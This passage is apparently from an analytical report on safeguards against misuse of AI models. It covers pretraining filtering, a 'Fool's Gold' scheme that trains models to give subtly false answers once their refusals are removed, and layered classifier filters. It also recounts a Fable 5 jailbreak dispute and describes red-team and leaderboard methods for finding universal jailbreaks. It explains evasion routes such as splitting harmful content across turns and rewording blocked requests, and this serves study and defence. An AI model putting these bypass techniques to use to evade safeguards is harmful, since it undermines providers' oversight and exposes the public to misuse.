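The same limitation could be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database that only trusted users can access. A vaccine researcher could then get informed help from the model, and a thief who copied only the parameters would not get the database.

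Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't protect models already downloaded. It also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more infectious without losing much that most users want, but finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, and a model trained without any programming material would be useless to most users. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, on models that were small by current standards and weaker than popular ones of similar size, so filtering may have side effects in larger models that it didn't have in theirs.

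### Misleading whoever removes the refusals

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training text. The false documents gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

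Russinovich of Microsoft leaves the knowledge in place and accepts that attackers will remove the refusals. His method, Fool's Gold, trains a model to refuse dangerous requests when unaltered, but to give plausible answers with crucial mistakes once someone has removed its refusals.

The developer first removes the refusals from his own copy and collects its answers to requests that the original model refuses. He then makes a false version of each answer by changing one element that the procedure depends on, such as a quantity or a temperature, and leaves the rest as convincing as before. Training combines three goals:

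- **False answers after removal:** with the removal simulated, the model should give the false version.
- **Refusals before removal:** the unaltered model should keep refusing the same requests.
- **Normal behaviour:** the unaltered model should respond to harmless requests almost exactly as the original did. This goal has twice the weight of either of the others.

In a second stage, the developer removes the refusals from the partly trained model, asks it each question many times, and has an automated judge separate useless answers from usable ones. Further training then makes useless answers more likely.

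A harmless experiment shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend in this way on whether its refusals have been removed. Russinovich trained a model to produce a fixed string of text while he simulated the removal of its refusals. The model produced the string in 0.55% of responses before its refusals were actually removed and in 99.98% afterwards. When he trained the same model without the simulation, it produced the string in 78% of responses before removal and almost never afterwards.

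#### How well it works

Russinovich tested the method on eight models, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After he removed their refusals, 51% to 90% of each of the seven models' answers to new dangerous requests had a flaw that would make the procedure fail. These shares were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models without the defence. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave flawed answers only 20% of the time.

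An expert's check suggests that these gains are overstated. The expert agreed with about 86% of the automated judge's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but found many flaws that the judge had missed, including in answers from undefended models. After correcting for this, Russinovich estimates the improvement at roughly half the original figure, though still above zero for the models the expert audited.

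An attacker can also ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. If the true values recur while the errors vary, a majority vote will identify them. Russinovich tried this with 64 answers to each of 24 requests.

| Model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with it | Correct procedures recovered from 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 2 of 24 |
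| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 6 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 15 of 24 |

The defence largely fails on Qwen3.5-27B, because a patient attacker with no expertise could recover most of the procedures. On Qwen3-14B, the errors were consistent enough that the vote produced wrong answers. The exact rates are uncertain, with only 24 requests per model.

An attacker can undo Fool's Gold more effectively by retraining the model on another model's answers than by retraining it only to comply. When Russinovich retrained the altered Qwen3-14B to be more compliant, without checking whether its answers were true, more than half of its answers stayed flawed. Retraining it on 100 answers from an unrelated model whose refusals had been removed cut the share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The attacker didn't need to verify those 100 answers, but they had to be mostly right, because deliberately false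 ones repaired nothing. An attacker with such a model could also ask that model directly, so Fool's Gold protects best when no comparable unprotected model is available.

The false answers appear only after someone changes the parameters. When Russinovich jailbroke the unaltered model, its answers were about as accurate as those of the original. An attacker who knows this would do better to bypass the refusals than to remove them, provided that a jailbreak works. Fool's Gold could therefore lead attackers to leave a known safeguard in place, contrary to the claim that they remove known safeguards first.

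False answers can be dangerous, because someone who follows a false recipe could injure himself or a neighbour. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and he treats making false answers reliably safe as an unsolved problem.

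#### Hardening or concealment

An earlier idea, a model that secretly gives wrong answers, depended on nobody knowing about it. Fool's Gold depends less on secrecy. Russinovich published the method and tested it against attackers who know about it, including some who look for a way to switch off the false answers. A novice who knows that many answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones to distrust. To that extent the method is hardening, but it only makes correct answers harder to get. The refusals are as easy to remove as before.

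The location of each error is a secret, like a cryptographic key. It makes a poor key because an attacker can find the error by looking up the facts, and the developer can't change the key after people have downloaded the model.

The hardening in Fool's Gold also depends on the developer keeping secret the original model from before the false-answer training. Anyone who obtained that model could remove its refusals and get accurate answers, so a theft or leak would permanently end the protection. The method can't help with models whose original versions are already public.

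Keeping the defence secret would help most against novices, but it could mislead honest people, who sometimes use altered models without knowing who altered them or how. Russinovich argues that any release would need a notice that altered copies may give false answers. Attackers would read the notice too, and those with enough expertise would start checking the answers.

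## Filters on hosted models

A hosted model's filter runs on the provider's computers, so customers can't reach it as someone who has downloaded a model could. They may find wording that the filter misclassifies, but they can't switch it off through anything they type unless the provider's software has a flaw.

Persuading the model not to refuse doesn't disable the filter either. Only the provider can switch it off, and providers sometimes do. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted and is available to a small group of approved organisations.

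### How a filter is built

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of rules behind them, and described the first version in 2025. Building one takes four steps:

1. Staff write rules in ordinary language for what the filter should allow and block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.
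2. A language model turns the rules into synthetic examples, which are invented requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. The developer trains a classifier on these examples until it gives harmful text high scores and harmless text low ones.
4. The developer chooses the threshold for blocking.

With synthetic examples, the developer doesn't have to wait for real attackers to supply material and can produce a new set whenever the rules change. But if the examples all phrase a certain kind of request in similar ways, the filter may misjudge that kind of request when it's worded differently.

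Anthropic reports that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so it stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's refusal training missed. If each attempt had an independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average instead of just over one. This is only a rough estimate of the extra effort, because attackers learn from failures and providers close accounts.

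The first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even that small increase affects many of them. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful and a filter catches 95 of those, a false-refusal rate of 0.38% means it also blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, or 40 for every harmful one it blocks.

### A cheaper successor

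The first version checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic's testers still got past it by splitting up or disguising harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked suspicious alone. The company therefore built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but required 50% more computing power.

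To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a fraction *f* of conversations, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

In a hypothetical example, if a cheap check adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model and passes 2% of conversations to a classifier that adds 25%, the average added cost is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%. The cheap check has to flag conversations liberally, because nothing blocks a harmful one that it misses. It can do so because the expensive classifier will clear most of the harmless ones without the user noticing. If the cheap check flags 98% of harmful conversations and the expensive classifier blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93% of harmful conversations.

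In the finished system, called Constitutional Classifiers++, the low-compute check is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations the model already computes. Anthropic argues that attackers can disguise text more easily than they can control these activations. It also found that the probe and the ordinary classifier catch different attacks.

| | First version | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
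| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found in testing | One | None so far |

In the example with a million requests, the successor's lower refusal rate means it would block about 500 harmless requests instead of 3,800. All the figures in the table come from Anthropic, which measured the successor's added compute and refusals on the traffic of two different models.

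Testers made 198,000 attempts on the successor over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. If skilled labour costs $100 an hour, finding it cost about $170,000. But one success is too few to give a reliable rate, so the true cost per vulnerability could easily be several times higher or lower.

Jailbreaks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. In testing, some lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Guessing would score 25%, so the most damaging jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over chance. Others did less damage, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

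### The safety margin

Anthropic sets the filter's threshold below the point where it thinks harmful requests begin, and calls the gap a safety margin. The filter therefore also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Without the margin, a small error would let a harmful request through.

Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests above 70 are dangerous. An attacker finds a rewording that lowers any score by 20 points. If the filter blocks requests above 70, he can reword a request that scores 80 down to 60 and get an answer. If it blocks requests above 40, the reworded request is still blocked. He can get a request that scores 50 past the lower threshold, but that request probably wasn't dangerous. The lower threshold leaves a margin that protects against small scoring errors, but a rewording that lowers scores by 50 points would get the request that scores 80 past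 both thresholds.

This margin inconveniences honest users. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of harmless requests in the earlier system, because a session may contain many requests, some flagged requests are harmful, and Fable's filters cover more subjects. Fable's filters also sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including ordinary ones, to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Switching models is less disruptive than a refusal, but it keeps biologists from using the better model, which they may have chosen for their research.

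The margin works best when requests can be clearly ranked from harmless to harmful. In computer security they often can't, because a defender looking for a flaw to fix and a criminal looking for one to exploit can send the same words. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference in such work is who is asking and with what authorisation. A filter that reads only the conversation has to treat both people the same way, so a wider margin blocks more defenders as well as more criminals.

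### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch post described filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). It also said that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would know when this happened. Attackers could therefore read what the filters covered and what they did when triggered.

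The filters had done well in testing. A public bounty, which rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. According to SC Media, these produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none. But a few other outside testers did succeed, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial.

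#### An early claim of a jailbreak

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got past Fable's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives, along with what he presented as Fable's system prompt, the instructions a provider gives a model before each conversation.

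Anthropic replied that he had only got the model to continue after it refused, and that the separate filters were still working. It said that Fable hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards.

Both sides could be partly right. If Pliny got Fable to answer requests it would normally decline, he bypassed its refusal training, even if the answers were of little use to an attacker. That wouldn't mean he had bypassed the filters, and he certainly hadn't removed them. Screenshots can't show how useful the answers were, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing them down. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that the restriction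 on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

#### The Amazon report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon produced the report that led the government to act. They reportedly took it to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes tests on code with flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic adds that in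 one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 12, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that his letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

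One specialist told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and others questioned whether export rules cover a model that people use remotely. Just Security noted at the time that the government hadn't published the order or its reasons.

#### What the bypass exposed

US officials described the bypass as far more serious than Anthropic did. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that in its first call the government gave no details and only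 asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and says the government provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its smaller Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

| | US officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
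| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the bypass opened | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work | Routine defensive work |
| Evidence made public | None beyond officials' statements | Results from other models | Her reading of the report |
| Preferred response | Take the model down until Anthropic fixed the problem | Improve the filter and restore access | Restore access and leave this ability alone |

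The public evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris. The most useful evidence is the test on other models, because an attacker gains little from a bypass if he can get the same result from another model without one. Moussouris's account agrees with Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she believed no other outside expert had seen it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by her account the signatories she knew hadn't read the report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much they valued the models than of what the bypass exposed.

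Still, known and planted flaws are a limited test. The researchers needed flaws they could identify so they could check the answers, and weaker models could find those flaws too. A greater worry is that the same ordinary request, applied to other code, might lead Fable to find flaws that no other public model could. Anthropic wants to block that, and reports that the technique exposed no such ability. Results on easy flaws can't prove this claim, and the government has published no evidence against it.

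The officials' motives are also disputed. The government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether security was the real reason.

#### The return

Anthropic responded with the new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, which could get past the classifier more often. The Commerce Department's AI-testing centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

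Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1. His letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, credits Anthropic with agreeing to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so the new filter may have been only part of the reason for the withdrawal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

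Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use open-weight and foreign models instead. Her argument is strongest for flaws that those models can also find, since blocking Fable then slows only the people who rely on it. The filter does hinder attackers when only Fable could find the flaw, so her argument is weaker in those cases.

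### Whether knowledge of the filters mattered

Fable's filters stayed in place until Anthropic took the whole model offline, so the claim that attackers remove known safeguards first is literally false in this case. Knowledge of the filters might still have made the bypass easier.

The launch post may have helped the Amazon researchers decide what to test, since they could learn from it that Anthropic was guarding cybersecurity closely, but it probably didn't help them find the gap. Their direct request failed, which would have revealed a restriction even if Anthropic had never announced one, and asking for a repair is an obvious next step for anyone with faulty code. Willison (2026) points out that coding models are meant to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. A programmer who had never heard of the filters could have sent the same request during ordinary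 work, though he might not have realised that he had found a gap.

The order of publication supports this view. Anthropic released its detailed list of blocked and allowed uses only after Fable had returned, so the researchers didn't need it. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, and Pliny's alleged system prompt, which reportedly described the filters and the switch to another model, didn't enable him to turn them off.

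Hiding the filters' actions might have slowed the researchers. If Fable had passed security questions to Opus 4.8 without notice, they would have had to judge from the quality of the answers which model they were using. Honest users would have had the same problem, and might have relied on a weaker model's check of their code without knowing it.

Anthropic's restriction on developing frontier language models can't serve as a comparison, because the company had disclosed it, even though users at first got no notice when it was applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, and users objected before anyone could learn much about how well concealment worked.

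Someone rephrasing requests in ordinary ways would therefore probably have found this gap without any published description. The researchers were skilled and particularly interested in testing the model, so the episode is weaker evidence about novices, who might not have known what to do with the answers. It does suggest that keeping a filter secret does little to protect it when the request that gets past it is one that thousands of honest people make every day.

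### A mathematical limit on filters

Anthropic doubts that any provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Goldwasser, Kreuter and colleagues have given a mathematical reason to expect gaps in at least some filters that check a request before it reaches the model. They assumed that such a filter has less computing power than the model it protects, which is normally true because providers want their filters to be fast and cheap.

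Under that assumption, they proved that there are language models for which no efficient input filter works. For such a model, some harmful prompts are computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones, which means that no filter with the limited computing power can tell the two apart noticeably better than by chance. In symbols, every such filter satisfies

|P(block | disguised harmful prompt) − P(block | harmless prompt)| ≤ *ε*,

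where *ε* is a very small number. A filter that blocks 1% of the harmless prompts will catch only about 1% of the disguised ones. To catch nearly all the disguised ones, it would have to block nearly all the harmless ones too, so moving the threshold doesn't help, and neither does a safety margin.

Hiding the filter doesn't help against these prompts either. The limit applies to every filter within the computing budget, so an attacker doesn't need to know which one the provider has chosen.

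The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes more broadly that jailbreaks will always exist if developers devote less computing power to safety than to capability. It also reports that other researchers have exploited the same imbalance in several commercial chatbots.

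The proof also doesn't establish how much work a real attacker would need to do. Anthropic's successor system held up better in tests than the first version, even though it uses far less extra computing and so, by the theorem's reasoning, leaves a larger gap between filter and model. A better-designed filter can evidently make attacks harder in practice even when it uses less computing.

The result for input filters does not cover other safeguards. A model with enough computing power to understand a disguised request could still refuse it, and a probe of its activations uses the model's own computation. An output filter can check the answer, although an attacker may try to disguise that too. A monitor that reads stored conversations can take longer than a filter that has to respond while the user waits. Anthropic now keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks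 spread over many requests, and business customers have to accept this storage to use the model.

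## Red-teaming and what the testers are told

In red-teaming, developers ask people to attack their safeguards to find weaknesses before hostile users do. The public usually hears the result as one short statement, such as that testers found no universal jailbreak. How strong this evidence is depends on who the testers were and what the developer had told them.

### What a result claims

A full description of a red-team result includes the testers' knowledge, access, time and skill, the version of the safeguard they tested, and whether they found a way past it. The testers might have read only the public help article, or they might also know the filter's written rules. They might use ordinary accounts, or accounts that the provider has promised not to close however many requests the filter blocks.

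If a novice with an ordinary account gets past a filter in an hour, an expert who has read the rules presumably can too. But if the novice fails, the expert might still succeed. Strong testers are therefore informative whether or not they get through, while weak ones are informative mainly when they do.

Suppose a developer wants a chemistry filter to cover 500 families of dangerous chemicals, but staff accidentally leave one family out of the rules. A team that has read only the help article sends 50 harmful requests, each about a randomly chosen family. The chance that all 50 miss the gap is (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 90%, so the team will probably report that the filter held. A second team gets the rules, compares them with a list of dangerous chemicals, and needs only one request to confirm the gap. The two teams can therefore report opposite results for the same filter, and both reports can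 be accurate.

The uninformed test is still useful because it measures how well the filter works against people who know only what is public, but its result stops applying once somebody leaks the rules or stumbles on the missing family. A developer who runs both tests on the same version also learns how much protection secrecy adds. In this example, an uninformed attacker needs 500 requests on average and an informed one needs a single request, so keeping the rules secret makes the first attacker send about 499 more requests, but it doesn't slow later attackers if he shares what he found.

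### Tests that adapt to the defence

A tester with a fixed list of attacks can find out only whether a safeguard stops those attacks. The developer may have trained the safeguard on the same list, which would make a perfect score unsurprising. Tests should adapt to the safeguard because a real attacker can study the finished defence before choosing how to attack it, as the title of a 2025 paper on testing such defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*, suggests.

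In an adaptive test, the tester revises each attempt based on how the safeguard responded to the previous one. Suppose a filter blocks all 100 attacks from a published list, but 30 of them work after a tester reworks them in response to the blocks. The same filter then scores 70% instead of 100%.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains that each adaptive test requires a fresh search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for thousands of attacks on several models. Adaptive tests also make models harder to compare, because each model faces different attacks and the outcome depends partly on the tester's ingenuity. Automation may reduce that dependence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

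### Outsiders, bounty hunters and government testers

| Testers | What they can establish | What they can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders with ordinary accounts and no inside information | What the public can do to the system as sold | How it would hold up if its details leaked |
| Participants in a bounty | That a weakness exists, if someone reports one | That nobody has found one, if no one does |
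| Government experts with inside access | How quickly skilled, informed people can get through | How the released version performs, if it differs from the one they tested |

Bounties attract many people with different ideas, but the developer often chooses who may take part. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. Some capable people stay away because of these terms, and one wrote on the forum Hacker News that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A bounty that turns up nothing therefore reflects only what the people who joined could find.

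A red-team result also reflects what the testers were willing to report. Suppose a bounty pays $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and a criminal offers $50,000. If nobody claims the bounty, the developer can't tell whether no such jailbreak exists or whoever found it sold it to the criminal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned of this risk when legitimate channels are missing or pay poorly.

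Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and can report it to other affected developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. These terms probably attract more testers, though perhaps fewer who make a living from this work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. A lack of jailbreak reports to these companies is therefore very weak evidence that their safeguards work. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

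Government testers can get help that a bounty hunter can't. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber requests for AISI's test of GPT-5.5, a model that preceded GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of these requests, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The AI news site The Decoder reports that this took six hours.

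Inside access had quickly exposed a serious weakness. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final configuration held up because the version it received had a configuration problem. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

In the Fable 5 tests, too, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, while participants in the public bounty found none. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the skill of AISI's testers and how much from their access.

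### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that also tests models for developers before release, published a leaderboard that puts a price on getting past each model's safeguards. Its testers used hosted models through the ordinary paid connection for programmers, so their access was close to that of any paying customer. The work went in stages:

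1. The researchers collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations were possible. The software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.
2. They tried every combination on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination advanced in a subject if it worked on at least half of the requests.
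3. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per subject, with the same pass mark.
4. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the subject. Any that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The price is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, corrected for combinations that largely duplicate each other. The 75% requirement matters because a trick that works once in 20 tries would be of little use in an attack with many steps.

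| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 chosen by an expert | Price by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The figure of $14,200 comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It is a lower bound based on a search that found nothing, so a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it. $14,200 isn't much of an obstacle for a criminal group expecting a large profit.

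The expert's skill made a large difference when everything else stayed the same. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Timm and colleagues found that the expert did best on the same models and subjects where random search had done best, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Only one expert took part, so another might have done better or worse.

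FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok. It says the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every subject tested, but the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds in at least one subject. The expert found ten jailbreaks that met the standard for biology on Grok 4.3, but none on the later Grok 4.5. Grok's cheapest subject to jailbreak was cyber, at $24.

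The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone who had to build it would pay far more for a first jailbreak, and copying a working jailbreak from a forum would cost nothing. So the prices are better for ranking the models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific, relevant and detailed enough to be harmful, but not whether they were correct. Anthropic had found in earlier tests that some jailbreaks made a model much worse at science questions, so some of the answers may have been useless. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found this loss disappears as models become more capable.

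The two developers whose models resisted the attacks, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the two that run bounties for jailbreaks. Outside reports may have helped them, but both had also spent more than a year building layers of filters, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether the reports or the filters made the models resistant.

### What "held" leaves open

When a random sample of *n* attempts contains no successes, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 1,000 combinations, that is 0.3%. If there are 100 million possible combinations, the search could have missed up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though the true number could be zero.

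The automated judges were also strict. In a check against human reviewers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If that miss rate held everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, although Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. It tested the models only in conversation, with at most a scripted follow-up, and not as agents with tools. "Held" therefore means that two models withstood fixed attacks in conversation during one week in July.

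AISI's results show why that qualification matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had found one in six hours before FAR.AI's tests began in late June. OpenAI's repairs might explain the difference, or FAR.AI's method might have been too weak to find what AISI found, and the published results fit both explanations.

GPT-5.6 Sol raises the same difficulty. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported, while AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI probably tested a version with those fixes, so the two results don't conflict. But a reader who knew only the leaderboard would think much better of GPT-5.6 Sol than one who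 had also read the system card. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, co-wrote an article five days after the leaderboard's launch that cites a universal jailbreak of the same model.

#### Later results

By late 2026, developers had released successors to all four models, and two newer public comparisons cover some of these successors. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which uses attacks from public red-teaming contests. For requests about chemical weapons, it reported a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would break a safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

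An attacker can try repeatedly, so his overall chance of success can be higher than these small percentages. If attempts were independent, he would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A single break also achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so the tracker can't show whether the gap FAR.AI measured has closed.

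Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of the data developers train their models on. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for a filter, because a test stops measuring anything useful once developers have trained on its questions. But secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. FAR.AI's price measure gives no such credit, so a model that refused everything would look impossible to break.

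### Grading a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers decide for themselves how urgent a reported jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria, and that a flaw one company puts in its top category another may consider minor. Developers also have a reason to rate flaws low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Both writers earn their living in this field and have had findings disputed or ignored, but the incentive they describe is real.

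Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, after the disagreement with the US government over Fable 5. It grades the outcome and impact of a jailbreak instead of only asking whether one is possible, as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) puts it. Levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

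- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Graders may raise it if they think the level is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

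#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in 2021 in logging software that a huge number of other programs used. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different dates and getting it to find this flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so the capability gain is well above zero and the graders go on to the other factors. Breadth depends on whether the technique would also find other flaws, and scores zero if it would not. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much work the model leaves to the attacker, and discoverability on whether the technique is already circulating. Even if the total is low, the graders could raise the level, because Anthropic's listed reasons for doing so include a new, critical flaw in widely used software.

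Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it gives an attacker no capability gain and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing at both dates, but other tools can now do it too.

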